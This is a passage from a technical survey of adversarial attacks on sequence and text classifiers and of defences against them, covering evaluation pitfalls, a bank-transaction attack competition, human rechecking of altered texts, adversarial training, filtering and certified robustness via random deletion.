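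If old transactions cannot be replaced, as under the budget that Breckenridge and colleagues use, only the three attacks that append transactions remain. Of these, sampling one transaction at a time does best on every measure in the table.

### An equal average is not an equal budget

Chakraborty and colleagues kept the distances of the attacks they compared within 10% of each other. They do not say whether this holds for each sequence or only on average, and matching distances only on average would not make the comparison fair.

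Suppose the model's prediction for each of ten sequences becomes wrong once the distance from the original reaches 8. One attack moves every sequence by 5 and never succeeds. Another moves five sequences by 10 and leaves the other five unchanged, so its average distance is also 5, but it succeeds on half of the sequences. With a limit of 5 on each sequence, neither attack would succeed.

This matters for PERMTPP because its training loss adds up the damage and the distance over all sequences, weighting each unit of distance equally. Its networks can therefore learn to make larger changes to sequences that are easy to damage. Standard PGD can't do this because it gives every input the same limit. Even when two attacks' distances match within 10% on each sequence, the remaining difference can decide the result if many sequences are near the point where the prediction fails. In the example,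 an attack at distance 7.5 fails on every sequence, while one at 8.2 succeeds on every sequence.

Chakraborty and colleagues explain that the rival attacks have no setting that controls the distance directly. A tester can instead run each attack at many noise levels and, for each sequence, keep the most damaging result within a fixed distance. Repeating this for several distances gives a curve for each attack.

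Averages over successful attacks can also mislead because a weak attack succeeds mainly on easy inputs. In tests by Guo and colleagues, TextFooler, which replaces important words with near-synonyms, succeeded against the language model BERT on 14% of short film reviews with a limit of 50 queries. It changed 11% of the words in those reviews. Their own attack, LBA, changed 14% of the words but succeeded on 91% of the reviews. Guo and colleagues therefore exclude attacks with much lower success rates from their comparison of quality. The remaining attacks start from the same kind of randomly altered text and have equal success rates, so only the quality of the altered texts differs.

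### The 2023 competition on bank transactions

Zaytsev and colleagues describe a competition that tested attacks and defences directly against each other. The task was to predict loan defaults from a client's last 300 transactions, and about 4% of clients defaulted. The organisers trained a GRU on 50,000 clients and gave participants 7,080 labelled histories.

| | Attack track | Defence track |
|---|---|---|
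| Task | Change up to ten transactions per client | Build a model that withstands such changes |
| First phase | Full access to the organisers' GRU | Full access to the GRU, tested against a simple attack |
| Tournament | Unknown models built by the defenders | Unknown attacks built by the attackers |
| Score | Fall in AUC | Harmonic mean of the AUCs on original and altered data |
| Participants | 58 | 42 |

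AUC is the probability that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random client who repaid, so guessing gives 0.5. The harmonic mean is low if either of its two values is low, so a defender can't score well by giving up accuracy on ordinary clients. New amounts had to stay within the usual range for their merchant code, narrowed slightly. In the first phase, half of the test set stayed hidden until the final ranking.

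The ten best participants from each track entered two solutions apiece in the tournament, and the organisers tested every attack against every defence. All attacks faced the same limit on each history, and all entries consisted of definite transactions. However, attackers could alter old transactions, which real clients cannot do.

With full access, the best attack lowered the GRU's AUC from about 0.69 to 0.25 after roughly two weeks of work. Reversing the GRU's ranking would have lowered it only to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If reversed, the altered ranking would have an AUC of 0.75, so it would predict defaults better than the GRU did. The attackers did not have these clients' labels, so they probably used a better prediction model of their own to decide whose risk scores to raise and whose to lower. The competition's score therefore depended on skill at forecasting defaults as well as fooling the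 GRU.

In the tournament, AUC fell by only about 0.05 on average, and hardly at all in some pairings. Each round used about 3,500 clients, of whom about 140 would have defaulted. A single AUC from so few defaulters has a margin of error of around 0.05, although comparisons on the same clients are more precise. Zaytsev and colleagues stress in their conclusion that financial models are vulnerable even to attackers without access, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

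The best attack was a discrete search. In each of ten rounds, it generated 10,000 candidate changes and kept the best 100. It chose at random whether to score the candidates with the organisers' GRU or with 100 gradient boosting models, which add up many small decision trees.

The winning defence team also used gradient boosting. One of its models averaged five boosting models, three of which ignored the features an attacker could change. Another added a filter trained on examples of attacks to remove suspicious transactions before the prediction. An appendix describes the best defence differently, as shuffling a client's transactions several times and averaging the predictions, so it is not entirely clear which version won.

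After the competition, Zaytsev and colleagues retested several of the models. The table gives AUCs with up to ten changes. The searches try 1,000 candidates per step and score them with the model named in the column.

| Target model | No attack | Random changes | Search on GRU | Search on boosting | Gradient attack on GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.396 | 0.692 | 0.334 |
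| GRU, averaged over nine random samples | 0.713 | 0.719 | 0.705 | 0.711 | 0.713 |
| Boosting | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.378 | 0.741 |
| Five boosting models | 0.752 | 0.746 | 0.747 | 0.535 | 0.754 |
| Boosting with filter | 0.753 | 0.746 | 0.756 | 0.716 | 0.752 |

The filtered model looks the most robust, but none of the attacks used that model's scores to search for changes. An attacker who could use those scores might find changes that pass the filter.

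### Why a failed gradient attack proves little

A search that uses the boosting model's own scores lowers the model's AUC from 0.742 to 0.378. The gradient attack lowers it only to 0.741, less than ten random changes do, so testing with that attack alone would make the model seem almost immune.

These two attacks had different access, so the gap does not show that searching is better than following gradients. A search that used only the GRU's scores left the boosting model at 0.719, so most of the additional damage came from access to the boosting model itself. Against the GRU, the gradient attack did more damage than the search (0.334 against 0.396). Decision trees have no useful gradients, so a gradient attack on them has to use a substitute model, and it may fail only because the substitute is a poor guide to the trees.

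The averaged GRU averages nine predictions, each made from a random 90% of the client's transactions. A gradient attack aimed at this model lowered its AUC only to 0.698, but the published results do not include a discrete search that uses the averaged model's own scores. On a second dataset, about clients leaving a bank, a search on the plain GRU lowered the averaged model's AUC from 0.764 to 0.593 with only five changes. The good results on the loan data therefore do not show that averaging makes a GRU robust in general.

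A gradient attack can also fail because the gradients are close to zero, random steps in the model make them noisy, or rounding undoes the changes. Raising the budget until the attacker may replace every event can expose some of these failures. With that budget, an attacker can copy a history that the model puts in a different class, so an effective attack must reach a 100% success rate. If a gradient attack levels off well below that, its search is failing, and its results at small budgets are weak evidence of the model's robustness.

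### Asking people to recheck successful attacks

Research on text has done more to check whether successful attacks are valid. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) showed people original and altered reviews and asked how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The average rating, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for a genetic-algorithm attack.

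They then tightened TextFooler's limits on word and sentence similarity until people roughly agreed that the meaning stayed the same, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rates on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

The difference in limits also made it unclear which search was better. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than the genetic algorithm's, but TextFooler allowed looser synonyms. With the same loose limits for both, the genetic algorithm succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's greedy search 91.1%. However, the genetic algorithm made more than 40 times as many queries to the model, so the greedy search might still succeed more often with an equal number of queries.

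In *Adversarial GLUE*, fewer than 11% of the attacks on initially correct inputs survived filtering. Automatic filters first removed the 60% to 80% of altered texts that failed to fool other models or changed too many words. Human annotators then rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the rest, either because they disagreed with each other or because most of them chose a different label. They therefore rejected fewer than the 90% or so of altered texts that Wang and colleagues say change the meaning or mislead people.

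Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, give an even higher estimate, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. They asked people to judge single word replacements and calculated the rate for whole texts from those judgements. For TextFooler, 24% of replacements passed when people saw them in context. A text with two replacements would then have a 0.24², or about 6%, chance of passing, and a text with three would have about a 1% chance. This assumes that the judgements are independent and that one bad replacement spoils the whole text.

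But a text's meaning can change without changing its label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to judge texts from nine attacks on film and service reviews. Participants gave the original label to 72% of altered texts and 89% of unaltered ones. If they misjudged altered and unaltered texts at the same rate, about 22% of the altered texts had really switched between positive and negative, rather than the 28% that the raw figure suggests.

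For TextFooler, participants gave the original label 86% of the time, close to the rate for unaltered texts. Many of its altered reviews therefore seem to lose some of their meaning but keep their sentiment, so a sentiment classifier that changes its prediction on them is wrong. For two other attacks the rate was only 55%, barely better than guessing. The problem persisted in the 2026 tests of Guo and colleagues, where volunteers gave the original label to 63% to 70% of altered short film reviews, depending on the attack, and 64% to 91% of long ones.

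Event-log labels also need rechecking, but the percentages do not apply to them. How to recheck a label depends on what determines it. People can tell whether a review is positive by reading it, but they cannot tell from 300 purchases whether a client will repay a loan.

| What determines the label | Example | How to recheck it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that the events do not affect | The client's age group | Unnecessary, since the label cannot change |
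| A rule or decision about the events | A permit rule or a loan approval | Apply the rule again or ask loan officers |
| A later outcome | Default or leaving the bank | Estimate it from similar cases or a simulator |

Changing a client's purchases does not change the client's age, so an attack on a model that predicts age from purchases keeps the correct label. It is unclear, though, whether anyone would make the altered purchases. Fursov and colleagues write that a manual assessment found their altered histories realistic, but they do not report how many histories they checked or how they rated realism.

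Loan approvals are the closest counterpart to the text studies. A bank could give its loan officers a mixture of real and altered traces, without revealing which is which, and ask whether each trace is possible and how they would decide. This would be a useful test of the decoded loan prefixes of Stevens and colleagues. The real traces serve as a control, because officers will not always agree with the recorded decision. If officers agreed with the recorded decision on 90% of real traces and 70% of altered ones, the calculation used for the reviews would give a share of changed labels of 25%.

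## Defending models against altered sequences

A defender can train a model on altered sequences, remove suspicious events before the model processes them, or build a model whose output provably stays the same for all changes within a given edit distance. The first approach, called adversarial training, is the most common. It gave partial protection on bank transactions, point processes and spiking networks, mostly against attacks like those in the training data. On spike recordings, it also sharply reduced accuracy on unaltered sequences.

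### Training against the worst alteration

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss. Adversarial training replaces each sequence's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′; θ), y) ]

S(x) is the set of alterations of x within the budget, y is the correct label and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model to withstand that attack. Each adjustment can change which alteration is worst, so the attack has to run again each round.

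Adversarial training is too slow with a discrete search. At 1 to 10 seconds per record, the search that Kireev and colleagues use for testing would take 28 to 278 hours to pass once through 100,000 records. A relaxed attack needs only a limited number of gradient steps, regardless of the number of marks, and each step can process a whole batch of sequences. Training with PCAA also uses one budget threshold at a time, while the attack tests tried several.

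The relaxation gap matters less to a defender than to an attacker. The relaxed set contains every real alteration, so the highest loss over mixtures is at least as high as the highest loss over real events. A model with a low loss on every mixture within the budget therefore also has a low loss on every real alteration within it. However, the model must also withstand mixtures that no attacker can submit, and the guarantee fails if the gradient search misses the worst mixture.

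### Adversarial training with PCAA

For each batch, Xu and colleagues run PCAA to find a distribution over altered sequences, sample from it with Gumbel-softmax, and adjust the model to lower its loss on the samples. If the distributions exceed the budget threshold ζ, they raise the weight of the budget penalty for the next batch.

The paper tests this defence on news articles and film reviews. It leaves out its intrusion records and gene fragments on the grounds that neither dataset has more than 1,000 samples, but it lists their sizes as 242,467 and 3,190. How well the defence works on event sequences is therefore unknown. The table gives results, in per cent, for a character-level CNN that classifies news articles.

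| Training | Error without attack | HotFlip succeeds | Greedy search succeeds | Full search succeeds | PCAA succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.70 | 79.72 | 74.43 | 83.09 | 80.75 |
| With HotFlip | 13.99 | 60.07 | 60.51 | 64.28 | 63.47 |
| With PCAA | 14.62 | 45.38 | 44.71 | 50.65 | 49.50 |

Training with PCAA lowered the success of all four attacks by 30 to 34 percentage points, so the protection carries over to searches that the model did not train against. It also raised the ordinary error from 8.7% to 14.6%, and the full search still succeeded half the time. The search results for the ordinary model almost exactly match the paper's earlier attack tests with four replacements, so the defence tests probably allowed four as well. PCAA reached 84.65% in those earlier tests, which suggests that the defence was tested against a weaker version of it.

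On film reviews, where attackers could use only synonyms, training an LSTM with PCAA cut the full search's success rate from 94.9% to 37.3% but raised the error on unaltered reviews from 15.5% to 18.6%. An older defence, ASCC, which trains on mixtures of synonym embeddings, did slightly better, with a 34.7% attack success rate and 17.8% error. Xu and colleagues point out that ASCC relies on similar words having similar embeddings. This may not be true of merchant codes or loan activities.

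The threshold ζ controls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the full search's success rate against the LSTM from 41.3% to 37.8% but raised the ordinary error from 16.1% to 18.4%.

### Robust embeddings for decision trees

Decision trees have no useful gradients, so this kind of training cannot adjust them directly. Kireev and colleagues train a neural network first and then pass its embeddings to the trees:

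1. The network's later layers learn from unaltered records, while its embedding table learns from records that Cat-PGD has altered. Any robustness therefore has to come from the embeddings.
2. An algorithm groups values whose embeddings lie close together and gives each group its average embedding.
3. Ordinary software trains the trees on the merged embeddings.

The second step is necessary because a tree can separate two values no matter how close they are. If Initial Review has the embedding 0.50 and Document Verification has 0.51, a tree can split at 0.505. After merging, replacing one activity with the other has no effect on the tree, but the tree can no longer learn from the difference between them.

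In the tests, the attacker had a budget in dollars. For the first dataset below, a new email address costs as little as $0.12, faking a different device costs $0.10, and a stolen card costs at least $20. A $10 budget therefore covers the first two but not the card. The table shows the percentage accuracy of boosted trees (LightGBM) on balanced data, where guessing gives 50%.

| Data | Budget | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Robust embeddings, no attack | Robust embeddings, attacked |
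|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | $10 | 81.2 | 53.9 | 79.3 | 78.5 |
| Credit applications | $1 | 74.1 | 49.2 | 68.1 | 67.5 |
| Simulated card payments | $100 | 83.1 | 69.9 | 79.6 | 72.5 |

On online payments, the defence lowers ordinary accuracy by 1.9 points and raises accuracy under attack by 24.6. If a bank weights the two accuracies by how often attacks happen, the defence raises the weighted accuracy when more than about 7% of cases involve an attack. On the simulated payments, it lowers ordinary accuracy by 3.5 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 2.6, so attacks would have to make up more than 57% of cases for the weighted accuracy to rise.

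Training the embeddings took 3 to 10 minutes per dataset. All three datasets contain records with fixed columns, so the tests cover only replacements. Merging embeddings would not stop an attacker from inserting events, because an added event still changes the sequence.

### Discarding events outside critical units

*An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* presents a detector that identifies malicious Android programs by the functions they call while running. Malware authors can freely add harmless calls but cannot remove calls that the malware needs, so the detector looks for short series of calls with one purpose, such as open, read and close for reading a file.

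To learn the units, the defence takes runs of at least three calls from unaltered logs, scores how well each separates malicious from normal behaviour, and keeps the best. In a new sequence, it keeps a call only if the call belongs to a unit that occurs completely and in the right order, possibly with other calls in between. For example, if the units are D C H and B G A, the sequence D E B G E C H A contains both, so the filter keeps D B G C H A and discards the two E's. A transformer then classifies the remaining calls.

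For the test, a neural network generated harmless-looking fragments, and an algorithm inserted them at random positions. The table gives the F1 score as a percentage at different insertion rates. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malicious sequences that the detector catches).

| Detector | No insertions | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
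| LSTM | 98.7 | 88.3 | 75.3 |
| LSTM after the filter | – | 93.8 | 87.0 |
| Adversarial training | – | 91.4 | 85.0 |
| Counts of critical calls | – | 92.2 | 91.1 |
| Full detector | 98.3 | 95.3 | 92.3 |

Most of the benefit comes from choosing the right calls. Adding the filter to a plain LSTM closes 12 of the 17 points between it and the full detector at 40% insertion, and a simple model that only counts the critical calls comes within about one point of the full detector. The filter also causes more false alarms, lowering the LSTM's precision from 99.3% to 93.6% at 5% insertion.

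The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the filter, since the insertion algorithm picks positions at random without querying the detector. An attacker who knew about the filter could insert complete units that are typical of harmless programs, which the filter would keep. The attacker could also break up a malicious unit, for example by replacing G in B G A with a different call that has the same effect. The unit would then be incomplete, and the filter would discard B and A as well. The paper argues that its approach can recognise such replacements, but the attack tests only insert calls. They show that the detector withstands random insertions, which is a much weaker result than robustness to a deliberate attack.

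Ordinary changes in software may be a bigger problem. Detectors trained on logs from 2013 or 2014 had an average F1 of about 0.72 on programs from later years, up to 2017. These detectors classified whole programs, so their scores are not directly comparable with scores on short sequences.

### What random deletion guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no alteration within a given budget changes the model's answer, so it also covers attackers who adapt. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) obtains one by deleting each event independently with probability p, classifying what remains, and repeating this many times. The averaged score g(x) is the share of random deletions after which the model chooses a particular class.

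Suppose an attacker inserts k events into x, which gives x′. In a random deletion of x′, all k inserted events vanish with probability pᵏ. What remains then has exactly the same distribution as a random deletion of x, so the average score in these cases is g(x). In all other cases at least one inserted event survives, and the average score is some number r between 0 and 1. Together,

g(x′) = pᵏ · g(x) + (1 − pᵏ) · r

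and subtracting g(x) from both sides gives

g(x′) − g(x) = (1 − pᵏ) · (r − g(x))

Since r and g(x) both lie between 0 and 1, they differ by at most 1, so the averaged score can move by at most 1 − pᵏ. With p = 0.9 and k = 2, both inserted events are deleted 81% of the time, so the score moves by at most 0.19. If the model classifies a client as reliable 95% of the time after random deletions, two inserted transactions cannot bring this below 76%, and the majority answer stays the same.

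The same limit applies to replacements. If the attacker replaces k events, random deletion removes all k positions with probability pᵏ in either version, and the remaining events are identical. If the attacker deletes k events, the equation holds with x and x′ swapped. Huang and colleagues prove the limit for any combination of k insertions, deletions and replacements, so it applies to Levenshtein distance.

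The deletion rate p limits the certified distance k. With two classes and a simple majority vote, pᵏ must be at least one half even if the vote is unanimous. For p = 0.9, k can therefore be at most 6.

Computing g(x) exactly would require checking every possible pattern of deletions, and a history of 86 transactions has 2⁸⁶ of them. The method instead estimates g(x) from a few thousand random deletions and uses a cautious lower bound, so the certificate holds with a high probability that the defender chooses.

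### The accuracy cost of deleting events

Huang and colleagues tested the method on Windows programs, which the model classifies as malicious or harmless from their bytes. Each byte counts as an event. The table compares the ceiling, calculated from p, with the median certified distance on the first of two datasets.

| Deletion rate p | Ceiling, in bytes | Median certified distance | Accuracy, Sleipnir2 | Accuracy, VTFeed |
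|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | – | – | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 6 | 97.1% | – |
| 0.97 | 22 | 22 | 97.4% | 92.1% |
| 0.99 | 68 | 68 | 98.1% | 86.9% |
| 0.995 | 138 | 137 | 96.5% | – |
| 0.999 | 692 | 688 | 83.7% | – |

The median certified distances are at or near the ceiling, so for a typical program the model gives the same answer after almost every random deletion. A longer certified distance therefore requires a higher deletion rate. At p = 0.995, the model was correct and certified against any 128 edits for 91% of programs, but the median certified distance was still only about 0.06% of the file size.

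Deleting events reduces accuracy less when a sequence repeats its evidence. If each event is deleted independently with probability p, a pattern of m particular events survives with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. At p = 0.9, this is 10% for one event, 1% for a pair and 0.1% for a group of three. A long program may contain many separate signs that it is malicious, some of which survive. A history of 86 transactions keeps fewer than nine on average, and Tom's four-event trace is deleted completely 66% of the time. Training the model on randomly shortened sequences helps it use the remaining events but cannot restore the missing information.

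A defender who cares mainly about one kind of error can increase the certified distance at the same deletion rate by changing the voting rule. At p = 0.995, Huang and colleagues raised the median certified distance for malicious programs to as much as 582 bytes without losing accuracy. By the formula, this means calling a program malicious if the classifier flags as few as about 5% of its randomly deleted copies. A bank could lower the voting threshold for fraud in the same way.

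### Deleting more from longer sequences

A fixed deletion rate is too high for short sequences and unnecessarily low for long ones. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate grow with the length n of the sequence:

p(n) = max( p_min, 1 − c/n )

When the deletion rate is above its minimum, p_min, an average of c events remain, regardless of sequence length. The value of c is set so that a sequence of average length gets the minimum rate. If the average length is 80 and the minimum rate is 0.9, c is 8. A history of 268 transactions then has a deletion rate of 0.97, which raises the maximum number of replacements the proof can cover from 6 to 22. Insertions and deletions change the length and therefore the rate, so the proof has to compare two rates.

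The tests used four text datasets and the language model RoBERTa. Compared with earlier certified methods, the mean certified distance rose by more than 50% on average, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most 2%. The largest gains were on long texts. The paper also reports that the median number of altered texts within the certified distance grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000, that corresponds to only four or five additional edits, because there are about ten million ways to replace a single token.

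### A certificate without sampling

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* describes LipsLev, which gives a deterministic guarantee after running the model once. LipsLev calculates G, an upper bound on how much one edit can change the margin, the gap between the scores of two classes. The certified distance is the margin divided by G, rounded down. If the margin is 2.6 and G is 1, the certified distance is 2, so no two edits can change the predicted class.

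G is the product of one factor for each layer. The factor for the embedding table, for example, is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. In an ordinary network, G is far too large to be useful. On short film reviews, one such network was 87.2% accurate but had a G of 129, and LipsLev certified none of its answers. Dividing each layer by its factor during training brings G down to 1. Accuracy then fell to 66.6%, compared with 55.7% for always giving the same answer. LipsLev certified 7.2% of reviews against one edit.

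The results were better on news articles, where an edit is a change to one character. The model was 74.8% accurate, and LipsLev certified correct answers for 38.8% of articles against one edit and 13.9% against two. Trying every possible single edit showed that the model stayed correct on 62.1% of articles, so LipsLev fails to certify many robust cases. Certification took about a hundredth of a second per article, compared with 29 seconds for trying every edit. LipsLev works only for convolutional networks. The paper notes that transformers have no finite G unless the defender modifies them.

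### Reordering, retiming and changed labels

These certificates suit settings where bank clients can only add transactions. If the model's window is full, adding k transactions also pushes out the k oldest, which is up to 2k edits. For random deletion the limit is still 1 − pᵏ, because each history has only k transactions that the other lacks.

Edit distance is a poor measure for reordering. Swapping two neighbouring events counts as two edits, so at p = 0.9 the general limit on the change in the averaged score is 0.19. Calculating the effect of a swap directly lowers that limit to 0.01, because the order matters only if both events survive deletion, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1. This advantage disappears when an attacker reorders the whole sequence, as PERMTPP can. If the order of 86 different events is reversed, random deletion leaves at least two of them, in the wrong order, 99.9%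 of the time. Some methods certify robustness to reordering by shuffling events and adding noise to their embeddings, but Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that those certificates usually do not cover even one insertion or deletion.

Retiming is harder still. If each event includes its timestamp, a retimed event counts as a replacement, whether it moves by a second or a month. Delaying all 86 transactions by one minute is then 86 replacements, far above the ceiling of six at p = 0.9. If each event instead includes the gap since the previous event, delaying one event changes two gaps and counts as two replacements. A useful certificate for timing would cover shifts up to a given size. For continuous inputs such as images, defenders average over random noise instead of random deletions. This could also work for timestamps, but combining noise with deletion would need its own proof.

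A certificate can also cover alterations that change the correct label. Huang and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" are one word apart. A sentiment model with a certified distance of one gives both sentences the same label, so it must be wrong about one of them. The same problem arises in the building-permit logs, where replacing one activity can change the correct label.
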